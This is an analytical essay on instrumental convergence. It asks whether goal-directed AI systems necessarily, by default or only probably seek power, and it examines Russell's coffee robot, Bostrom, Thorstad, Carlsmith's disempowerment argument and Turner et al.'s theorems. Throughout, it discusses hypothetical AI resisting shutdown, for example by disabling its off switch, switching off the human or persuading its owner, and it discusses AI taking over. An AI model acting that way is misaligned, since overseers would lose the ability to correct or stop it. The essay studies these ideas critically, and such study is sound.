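# Whether AI systems with goals must seek power, or only probably will

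## The claim about power-seeking, and what "necessary" and "probable" mean

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The most debated of these is power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) developed the thesis, but it also applies to people and companies. Money, for example, is useful both to someone who wants a yacht and to someone who wants to cure malaria. The thesis matters for AI because a system that sought power on a large scale, for almost any goal, could compete with people for resources and control.

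Writers disagree about how strong a claim the arguments support. Some write as though power-seeking has to happen. Others hold that it will happen unless someone prevents it, that it is likely, or only that nobody can rule it out. Evidence for one of these claims can fail to support another at all.

An agent is anything that selects actions to bring something about, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A chess program's policy, for example, specifies its move in every position. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to something else.

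Engineers train the policy of a modern AI system rather than writing it by hand. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that in reinforcement learning, designers run the system on a task, score the result with a reward signal, modify the system so that it will score better, and repeat. This can produce a very competent system that does something its designers never intended. The paper describes one system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but was rewarded for in-game points. It steered in circles, collecting points, and did not win the race. If designers can't be sure what an advanced system's final goals will be, a prediction that holds across a wide range of final goals is useful, and instrumental convergence is meant to provide one.

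### The coffee robot

The standard illustration comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article for Scientific American, he imagined a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. Even without a built-in fear of death, the robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. This incentive is "a logical consequence" of the fact that a dead robot can't fetch coffee. Russell (2019) later summarized the point as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

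Russell gave a more exact version in a public argument with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell's model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, and a numerical reward. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the agent "will necessarily press that button".

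Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If pressing the button also reduces the payoff by *c*, pressing is better only when *p* is larger than *c*. A robot facing a small risk of being switched off and a large reduction from pressing therefore leaves the button alone.

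Russell describes a change to the robot in his coffee example that would remove its incentive to resist shutdown. In the Scientific American article, he proposes a machine that aims to realize human values but is uncertain what they are. Such a machine has reason to keep its off switch working, since a human who reaches for the switch is probably about to stop it from doing something humans don't want. Russell therefore claims that machines of a certain kind will resist shutdown in certain circumstances, not that every capable machine will.

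### Five strengths of claim

It helps to have names for the different things that "will seek power" can mean.

- *Strict necessity*: the outcome cannot fail to occur, whatever else is the case. Among any thirteen people, at least two have birthdays in the same month.
- *Conditional necessity*: the outcome cannot fail to occur once stated conditions hold, but the conditions themselves may fail. Someone who reaches the station after the last train has left misses it.
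- *Default claim*: the outcome occurs unless something counteracts it, with no probability attached. A running bath overflows unless someone turns off the tap.
- *High probability*: the outcome occurs in most cases and may fail in some. Someone holding one ticket in a raffle of a thousand will almost certainly not win.
- *Mere possibility*: nothing rules the outcome out. A fair coin may land heads ten times in a row, which happens about once in a thousand attempts.

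Default claims are easy to mistake for forecasts. A running bath overflows unless someone intervenes, but very few baths overflow, because people turn off the taps. To estimate how often baths overflow, we also need to know how often people forget to turn off the tap.

A proof that a system will seek power under certain conditions can be used to estimate the probability of power-seeking only if we already have a probability for those conditions. If A guarantees B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the proof has four independent conditions, each 80% likely to hold. The chance that all four hold is about 41%, so the probability of power-seeking is at least that high. It could be higher, because the system might seek power for reasons the proof does not cover.

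### The scope error

"Necessarily, if A then B", written □(A → B), does not entail "if A, then B is necessary", written A → □B. In the traveller example, it is necessarily true that if she arrives after the last train has gone, she misses it. She does arrive late, but it doesn't follow that she was bound to miss the train, because she could have left home earlier. That conclusion follows only if her lateness was itself necessary, in which case □(A → B) and □A together entail □B.

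Russell's button has the same structure. It is beyond dispute that, given the model (A), the optimal agent presses the button (B), but this does not by itself make B necessary.

This distinction helps explain much of the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be optimal, since a robot that wasn't omnipotent would risk retaliation. Russell answered that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Both had a point, since Russell was defending the conditional and Zador was doubting that real robots would meet its conditions. LeCun doubted this too, because he thought people able to build a superintelligent machine would hardly be foolish enough to give it a bare objective with no safeguards. Russell replied that engineers already build systems around fixed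 objectives that turn out to be wrong, and he pointed to social media platforms that maximized clicks. That is empirical evidence about how often these conditions are met, a question on which the mathematics of the toy model has no bearing.

A slide from one of Russell's talks leaves out the conditions its conclusion depends on. The robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't if it's dead, and that therefore "I must disable my off-switch". The first "must" is an instruction. The last is a claim about means, and it is true only if someone might otherwise use the switch and disabling it is the best available remedy. Russell supplies these caveats elsewhere, but readers who know only the slogan could easily conclude that disabling the switch is necessary, which he never proved.

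### How the first authors put it

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, set out the idea before the term "instrumental convergence" existed. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he identified several "drives" that he expected in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". The claim covers every design but describes a default, because he defined a drive as a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He concluded that intelligent systems need careful design to keep them from behaving harmfully, which suggests he thought harmful behavior was avoidable. In the abstract on his own site (2007), he is even more guarded in places, writing that "almost all" systems will protect their goals from modification and that some "exceptional" ones will want to change them.

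Omohundro's later wordings keep to the default reading. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro 2013) describes drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) recasts each drive as a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means you play none, you should try to stay on. The word "should" makes this advice, which almost nobody could dispute. It becomes a prediction only if we also assume that the system will do what its goal gives it reason to do. Omohundro also named goals for which the advice fails, such as turning yourself off, and set them aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

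The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its most cited formulation. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he states it in three ways that differ in strength. He writes in the abstract that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". In the text, he writes that some instrumental goals are "likely to be pursued by almost any intelligent agent". In the official statement of the thesis, which is the weakest of the three, he argues that certain instrumental values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents" because attaining them would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

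Anyone who cites Bostrom for the claim that nearly all advanced systems will seek power is relying on his gloss, which says "almost any", and not his thesis, which says "many". "Many" is a much weaker claim, since it can describe a minority. Bostrom also says that an agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may gain too little from them to justify the effort, and that competition among agents of similar power complicates the reasons for seeking power in ways no one yet fully understands. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull, which people can lack even when they have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return.

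Neither author claims strict necessity. Omohundro makes a claim about what happens by default, and Bostrom makes one about what is likely, without giving a probability. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Russell's slogan likewise holds "by default and barring other measures", and only for an agent that understands that being shut down would prevent it from fetching the coffee.

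### Every system, most systems, at least one

Claims about power-seeking also differ in how many systems they cover. A single exception refutes the claim that *every* advanced system with goals will seek power, and exceptions are easy to find. Bales and colleagues, for example, mention the goal of doing nothing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, makes the general point that a claim that all possible minds have some property has many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does has many chances to be true.

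For this reason, most defenders of the claim say it holds for *most* goals. Arbital gives a rough definition of "most". The definition starts with all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, and keeps those that a realistic agent could use as a goal. A strategy counts as convergent if, for at least 90% of these goals, the best policies an agent could find would include it. The entry describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary, to be judged by whether it looks right "in an intuitive sense", and no one has counted how many of these goals meet that condition for any strategy.

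Even a rigorous count of this kind would be about possible goals, and developers do not choose goals at random. The theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) give "most" a precise meaning, but turning a count of goals into a probability requires a measure over goals, which is a weighting by how likely each goal is. Arbital states explicitly that a convergence claim is about the space of possible designs and is not a prediction about any particular laboratory.

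The claim that *at least one* system will seek power is the easiest to establish, and in some circumstances it would be enough to worry about. If each of 100 systems has a 1% chance of seeking power, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the 100 systems are copies of a single model in similar circumstances, they will mostly behave alike, and the figure is closer to 1%.

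### From useful to catastrophic

So far, "seek power" has meant anything from keeping a switch intact to taking over the world. The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes these meanings in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He finds two claims in Bostrom's formulation and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe requires.

He calls the first goal realization. Applied to power, it is the claim that having power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. This claim about usefulness is hard to deny. Several authors, including Bales and colleagues, define instrumental convergence as only this claim.

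Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power. It is harder to establish because agents have more than one goal and will not always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that something would help an agent also doesn't show that the agent would choose it over the alternatives. In Arbital's example, paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but so would paying someone else $400.

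The bank example shows that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad does not rob banks because his other values weigh against it. The example does not show that AI systems will have such values, and Russell's coffee robot has none. To judge whether a given system would seek power, we therefore need to know what else it values, and how strongly.

Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. It differs from goal pursuit in degree. Most people seek some money, but far fewer seek great wealth at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, partly because most people would find the prospect unappealing. An argument that agents want some power therefore does not establish that they want that much. Bostrom tried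 to fill this gap by arguing that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence to seek unlimited resources. However, he was describing a superintelligence that had no serious rivals and could expand using few resources, so his conclusion depends on those conditions.

Thorstad targets an argument by Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, that has six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building aligned ones, whose goals and behavior are what people intend, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad restates the premises as flat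 assertions, but Carlsmith made each one conditional on those before it, so that a reader can assign a probability to each and multiply them. According to Bales and colleagues, Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. Assigning about 68% to each of the six premises gives roughly 10%.

So the best-known version of the argument for catastrophe is probabilistic throughout. Its fourth premise is also only about *some* systems, whereas catastrophic goal pursuit concerns a wide range of them. One could reasonably object that Thorstad demands too much, since a single sufficiently capable system might be enough. But Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's premises about alignment and power-seeking draw their support from the wide-range claim. Without it, "some systems will" weakens to "some system might", and the probability needs other support. Bales and colleagues advise readers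 to take the arguments in this area as aiming at plausibility "rather than very high probability or proof", which seems about right.

### What depends on the answer

If power-seeking were strictly necessary in any AI system with goals, no design, training method or law could prevent it, and the only choice left would be whether to build such systems. Some writers reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, that AI must evolve against human life. If power-seeking is necessary only under certain conditions, people can also try to change those conditions, as Russell does when he makes the robot uncertain about its objective. If AI systems seek power by default, the outcome depends on whether countermeasures work and whether developers will pay for them. And if power-seeking is merely probable, developers can try to make it less likely. They might still decide not to build, since a 10%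 chance of permanent disempowerment would be an extraordinary risk to accept, but they would weigh that risk against the benefits and consider how far they could reduce it.

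## Whether having a goal makes seeking power necessary

Set out in full, the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot looks like this:

1. The system has a final goal.
2. Having more power would raise the chance of achieving that goal.
3. The system takes the means that raise the chance of achieving its goal.
4. Therefore, the system seeks more power.

If "the means" covers every means that would help, it follows that any system that meets the premises will seek power. That would be a conditional necessity, so the argument applies to real systems only if they meet the premises.

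People disagree about what it takes for an AI system to have a goal. At least one of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne takes talk of AI goals literally, according to their paper *AI Survival Stories*. Other people use the word as shorthand for a pattern in what the system does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, some philosophers think that a tendency to take means to one's ends is part of what it is to have an intention or a desire at all. If they are right, anything with a goal in the full sense has some tendency to take means to it, which partly establishes the premise about taking means. But it is then harder to show that a particular AI system has a goal, because useful behavior alone wouldn't prove it.

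The premise about power is Thorstad's goal realization claim applied to a single system. It is plausible for a great many goals, but not for all.

The premise about taking means is much weaker, because no agent takes every means that would help. Someone who can get to San Francisco for $400 doesn't also buy the $20,000 ticket in Arbital's example. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* allows an agent to skip a sufficient means if it takes another that is equally good.

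We could repair the premise by saying that the system takes whatever means its goal requires, or that it follows the best plan available. But then we must also change the premise about power to say that the goal requires power, or that the best plan includes seeking it, even given its drawbacks. The fact that power would help doesn't establish either claim.

### What the coffee robot needs

An agent needs some power to achieve any goal, because it has to be able to affect something. But it only needs enough for that goal, and it may already have enough. A robot on an errand to a café doesn't need to seek more power if it has working wheels, a charged battery and enough money.

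Suppose there is a probability *p* that someone switches the robot off before it brings the coffee, and a probability *q* that a colleague then brings the coffee instead. If nothing else can go wrong, the coffee arrives with probability 1 − *p* + *pq* when the robot leaves its switch alone, and is certain to arrive when the robot disables the switch. Disabling the switch therefore raises the probability of coffee by *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* is 10%, the increase is 10 percentage points with no colleague, one point with a colleague who steps in nine times out of ten, and zero with a colleague who always does.

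This assumes that the goal is for the coffee to arrive. If the goal is for this particular robot to fetch it, a colleague can't do it instead, and the robot has to stay on, though only until it hands over the cup. Russell's slogan is about the robot fetching the coffee, which makes survival look more necessary than it is when the owner just wants coffee.

Neither version of the goal requires the robot to control the power grid, though control might help a little, since a blackout could stop the café's coffee machine. If the chance of a blackout during the errand is one in 100,000, controlling the grid can add at most 0.001 percentage points to the chance of success. If trying to take control carried even a 1% risk of someone noticing and stopping the robot, the attempt could lower the chance of success by a thousand times that amount. The robot's goal therefore gives it a reason to keep away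 from the grid.

### Aristotle's house and the goals of machines

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain in what sense an AI system needs things like resources. Something is hypothetically necessary if it must be the case for some end to be achieved. Aristotle distinguished this from what cannot be otherwise, given the nature of things. For example, wood has no tendency to become a bed, but if a carpenter is to make one, the bed has to be stable, roughly flat and a suitable height.

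Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts, like a bed, whose ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them. He reads talk of a system "pursuing" something as a description of how it functions. Given an end, a time horizon and an environment, certain enabling conditions become hypothetically necessary. For example, if training rewards long-range planning and the system then operates where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer asked for it. Ends can also conflict, since what training rewards may differ from what the company deploying the system wants, and both may differ from what its users want.

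Fourie also describes how such behavior can arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and runs into someone who owes him money. Each had a reason to be there, but neither went to meet the other. Similarly, a training set, a user's request and some feature of the infrastructure might combine to produce behavior that looks like self-preservation, even though the system's goal didn't require it.

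These two explanations support very different conclusions. Where hypothetical necessity applies, any system that achieves a particular end, over a particular period and in a particular environment, will have met the enabling condition. If the end, period or environment changes, the necessity may disappear. Accidents show only that power-seeking is possible. Complex systems will sometimes surprise us, but that gives us no reason to expect that the surprises will usually involve power, or that systems with different goals will produce the same ones.

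Even hypothetical necessity isn't enough to support the means-end argument. A house requires bricks, but the builder might give up before getting any. Aristotle's principle is about what must be true if an end is *achieved*, whereas the means-end argument is about what a system will do because it *has* the end. Fourie bridges this gap by appealing to training, saying that the policy a system learns "may" come to include means that work. That is a claim about what training tends to produce, which Aristotle's principle can't establish.

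Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of AI systems rather than try to eliminate them as faults. This conclusion is right about instrumental goals in general, since any system doing something complicated has to do other things first, but it is less convincing about power. Fourie himself suggests shortening a system's planning horizon to reduce its need for resources and self-preservation. If a short enough horizon removes that need altogether, people can eliminate those goals by changing one of the conditions they depend on.

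### Goals that extra power does not serve

Some goals are so easy to achieve that extra power doesn't improve the chance of success. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of wanting to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now. He is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Extreme wealth would defeat some other goals, such as being middle class.

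Time limits also reduce the value of power. A robot that must deliver one cup of coffee within ten minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year to produce results. But the limit has to be part of the goal. A robot whose goal is for its owner to have coffee every morning from now on has reason to prepare for errands years away, even if each errand takes only ten minutes.

Being switched off can even be the best way to achieve a goal. A building's control system whose only goal is to use as little electricity as possible tonight may do best by turning everything off, including itself. But if the staff kept turning the system back on, it would have a reason to stop them, and so to seek some control over them.

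A defender of the means-end argument could reply that no goal is ever finished, because an agent can't be certain that it has succeeded. After the robot delivers the coffee, there is a tiny chance that its sensors are wrong and the cup is empty. More sensors, and more computers to analyze their readings, would reduce that chance slightly. On this view, an agent always has a use for more resources, even if its goal takes few to achieve.

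This is a serious reply if the agent cares only about raising the probability of success, however small the increase and however much it takes to get it. It isn't obvious that a rational agent must be like this. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that a rational agent must often look for an acceptable way of achieving its ends rather than the best possible one. Such an agent checks the cup and stops. Whether a given AI system would stop depends on how it treats tiny improvements, which we can't tell just from knowing that it has a goal.

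Agents may also have several goals, or rules that they will not break. Extra goals can make an agent either less or more likely to seek power. Thorstad's concern for fairness keeps him from robbing banks, but someone with ten projects to pay for has more use for money than someone with one. Rules are more reliable because they remove options instead of making them less attractive. In the coffee example, a robot that merely dislikes disabling its switch will still do it if the risk of shutdown is high enough, while a robot with an unbreakable rule against it never will. However, a rule blocks only the routes to power that its wording covers. A rule against disabling the switch still leaves the robot free to talk its owner out of pressing it.

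These examples refute the claim that every system with a goal must seek power, but they don't show that exceptions are common.

### Sharadin on promoting a goal

Sharadin's gum example is part of a broader argument about what it means for an action to promote a goal. He starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella if that helps them stay dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin takes Bostrom to claim that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.

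The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this needs a baseline for comparison. Sharadin considers three baselines and finds a counterexample to each.

- *Doing nothing.* Suppose a candidate will get a job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, but it can't raise his chances above those he has by doing nothing.
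- *Not doing this particular thing.* A candidate would get the job by writing to either the chair or the dean. If he didn't write to the chair, he would write to the dean. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job, yet on this definition it doesn't promote it.
- *The chance just before the action.* An academic will probably publish regularly, so her chance of tenure is already about 91%. If she publishes only sporadically, it falls to 75%. The definition implies that publishing sporadically works against her goal, even though publishing nothing would leave her with a chance of 0.1%.

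Sharadin's solution is to define promotion as a comparison between two actions. Doing X *rather than* Y promotes a goal if achieving the goal is more likely given X than given Y. In his example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he might want if he cooks and eats people rather than poison. This gives us reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to face that choice.

Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal an AI system might have, but few systems will have to choose between those two options. Sharadin notes that we could prevent the choice from arising by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. Systems might often have to choose between extreme and moderate resources, and acquiring extreme ones would be dangerous. But for many goals, including buying gum, acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would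 not promote the goal.

He also tests a rival definition, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. If someone's goal is to count all the sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99% of it is a closer match than one in which she has counted 50%. Owning vast resources doesn't by itself make the match closer, so on this definition it doesn't promote her goal. This part of the argument is less persuasive, because the definition seems to rule out ordinary preparation as well. Saving for a house doesn't by itself make the world more like one in which you own it, yet it is plainly a means to buying one. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders could add the likelihood of success to the definition, which brings back the comparison between actions.

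Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and more resources do seem better for these. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that superintelligent systems would usually have open-ended goals. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not spend his life pursuing them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so it might make an agent less likely to achieve even an open-ended goal.

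There are good replies to parts of Sharadin's argument. He attacks a claim about almost all goals, which is stronger than Bostrom's official thesis about many agents and a wide range of goals. The passage he quotes from Bostrom is about agents with goals like calculating pi, counting grains of sand or making paperclips, so the gum buyer is not a direct counterexample to it. Sharadin knows that Bostrom allows exceptions, and he argues that there are enough easy and modest goals to matter, though neither he nor Bostrom has counted them.

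Sharadin's focus on *extreme* resources also leaves out smaller kinds of power. If someone might switch a robot off before it reaches the store, disabling the switch makes the robot more likely to get its gum. Disabling the switch is realistic and dangerous, and it helps even with a goal as modest as getting gum. The robot might have stronger reasons to leave the switch alone. Sharadin points out that the argument he criticizes leaves open how strong an agent's reasons are, and he thinks reasons to acquire extreme resources are likely to be very weak. But even a weak reason can determine what an agent does if the agent has no reasons against acting on it.

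### Whether greater capability removes the costs

The usual response to objections about the time and risk involved in seeking power is that they apply to people but will not apply to a sufficiently capable machine. A system that could outwit the police would not need to worry about them as a thief does. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AI systems that were vastly more powerful than humans. If they are right, such systems could pursue resources quickly and safely, which would shrink the difference between having resources and pursuing them.

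But greater capability also reduces how much some agents would gain from power. Suppose success is worth 1, and a clumsy robot has a 90% chance of buying its gum, which extra power would raise to 95%. The gain is 0.05, so the robot has no reason to seek power if doing so has a downside of 0.2. Now suppose a far more capable robot succeeds 99.99% of the time, and power would raise this to 99.999%. The gain is 0.00009. If the downside has fallen to 0.001, power still isn't worth seeking, but if it has fallen to 0.00001, it is. For goals that an agent can finish, the answer depends on whether the gain or the downside falls faster as capability grows. For open-ended goals, the gain need not fall at all, so the reply is much stronger.

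Greater capability doesn't weaken every reason against seeking power, either. Better lock-picking tools make burglary easier, but they don't make it more attractive to someone who thinks burglary is wrong. If a system has values or rules against seeking power, they can hold it back however capable it becomes. Rivals can also keep seeking power difficult or risky, because a system that could easily outwit people might still face other systems as capable as itself.

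The argument also risks being circular. Humanity may well be unable to deter a system that is already vastly more powerful than humans, but that doesn't explain why the system sought such power when people could still have stopped it. Perhaps it waited until the risks were low, or perhaps people gave it the power because it was useful, but each explanation adds a further condition to the argument.

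### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Acquiring power usually brings benefits later. If a system spends a year acquiring resources, the effort serves its present goal only if it still has that goal, or a similar one, when it uses them. This is one reason goal preservation is on the standard list of instrumental goals. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips seems to have a reason to keep wanting to make them.

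Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality, and that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards.

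A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day she does something else. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never instrumentally irrational.

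Their position fits a common view of what rationality demands. Way defends this view in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, where the demand is *either* to intend the necessary means *or* not to intend the end. The requirement applies to the whole conditional "if you intend the end, you intend the necessary means", like the "necessarily" in □(A → B), so an agent can satisfy it by giving up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes the objection that an agent could also satisfy it by ceasing to believe that the means is necessary, which seems less rational than taking the means or giving up the end.

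Marian's critic replies that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps her goal, yet she chooses not to keep it. The paper anticipates this reply, which it calls the "delay objection", and answers that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. The critic responds that neglecting a necessary means makes someone instrumentally irrational, whether or not she later fails at a goal she still has.

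The critic's argument seems stronger. If Marian wants a blue wall, her choice on the first day prevents it, and her indifference on the second day doesn't change that. The paper's answer works better if her goal is only to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time. Tenenbaum's work suggests a different reply. According to Andreou, Tenenbaum holds that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. If he is right, Marian could be irrational across the two days even if we can't say when.

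The usual argument in decision theory is simpler. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents it using a utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome. If an agent cares only about maximizing this score and can predict that an action would change the function, it will never choose that action, because the result would be worse according to its current function.

Whether a machine protects its goal depends on how it scores the future. Suppose it makes ten paperclips a day for 100 days, and on the first day it could switch its goal to baking ten cakes a day without losing any of that day's output. If it looks only one day ahead, it scores both options at 10 and may well switch. If it scores all 100 days by its *present* goal, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 10, so it keeps the goal. If it scores each day by the goal it has *on that day*, both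 options are worth 1,000. A goal that is trivially easy to achieve would score even higher, and a participant in the discussion points out that such a machine would want to give itself one immediately. In symbols, where *V*ₜ is the machine's goal on day *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of the world that day, the machine protects its goal if it maximizes the sum of *V*₁(*s*ₜ), but not if it maximizes the sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ).

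Even a machine that judges the future by its present goal won't always protect that goal. If people would switch the machine off when they found out it wanted only paperclips, changing its goal might lead to more paperclips than keeping it.

In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He says the paper argues only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, and doesn't predict what any agent will do. One participant argues that developers will probably build systems that protect their goals anyway, because humans roughly do this, current AI systems seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it relies on assumptions about which systems people will build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom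 wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

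## What the theorems about most goals prove

Exceptions such as Sharadin's gum buyer don't settle whether most goals give an agent reason to seek more power. Answering that requires defining goals precisely enough to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues did this for a simple kind of agent in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Much of the later debate starts from the version they published in 2021.

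### The model

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, as Russell does with his coffee robot, but they begin by leaving out the rewards. That leaves a map of a finite number of states, showing where each action leads. A reward function then assigns a number to every state. In this model a reward function represents a goal, so counting goals means counting reward functions.

At each step the agent collects the reward of the state it is in. A discount rate between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much later rewards matter, because a reward *t* steps away counts for only γᵗ of its full value. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and at γ = 0.99 for about 90%. An optimal policy makes the discounted total as large as possible. If *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total available from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, then

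POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average is over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. A state's power is therefore the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there on, averaged over many different goals.

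Suppose a robot stands in a room with a shutdown button and a door. The button puts it in a state it can never leave. The door leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the robot stays for good in whichever room it enters. Let each state's reward be an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one state, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards. So the robot seeks more power by going through the door than by pressing the button.

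These figures depend on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to be off, shutdown has the most power a state can have and the hallway has none. Turner and colleagues point this out and address it by counting how many distributions of goals give each state more power than the other.

### Eighteen out of twenty-four

Now suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. It can end in shutdown or in any of the three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to these four endings. Shutdown is best only when it gets the 3, and the other rewards can then be assigned to the rooms in six ways. In the other 18 cases, a room behind the door gets the 3, so the robot goes through the door.

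The theorems use "most" in this sense. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, list all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many arrangements favor each action. At least as many favor the action that leads to the larger set of options. The proof relies on swapping rewards. If shutdown has the highest reward, 3, then exchanging its reward with the first room's makes the robot prefer the door. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so at least as many must favor the door as favor shutdown. In this example we can also swap with the second or third room, which turns the six arrangements that favor shutdown into 18 that favor the door.

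Some of the rewards can be equal. If they are 1, 1, 0 and 0, there are six distinct arrangements, and shutdown is not the only best choice in any of them. In three, both 1s are behind the door, so the door is better. In the other three, shutdown and one of the rooms each have a 1, so the door and shutdown are equally good.

If there are *n* rooms behind the door and rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each of the *n* + 1 endings is equally likely to be the best. The probability that going through the door is best is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 75% for three rooms, 99% for 99 and 99.9% for 999. It approaches 100% as *n* grows but never reaches it, because shutdown always has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being best.

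The result also depends on γ, which sets how much the robot values later rewards. At γ = 0 the robot looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the hallway and ignores the rooms beyond. Each option has the higher reward in half of cases. With three rooms and evenly spread rewards, the door is the better choice in 1/2 + γ/4 of cases, which rises from 50% at γ = 0 toward 75% as γ approaches 1. This fits Fourie's suggestion that a shorter planning horizon would weaken a system's need for self-preservation.

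### What the count guarantees

Once we fix the model, it follows necessarily that 18 of the 24 reward functions favor the door. But this is a fact about the set of reward functions. A robot whose own reward function gives the 3 to shutdown will press the button every time, however many others favor the door. We also can't infer from the count how likely a given robot is to have one of the 18, because that requires a probability distribution over goals.

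Turner and colleagues explain in a footnote that their "most" gives every arrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad goes further and objects that we can learn little about an actual agent from rearranged values.

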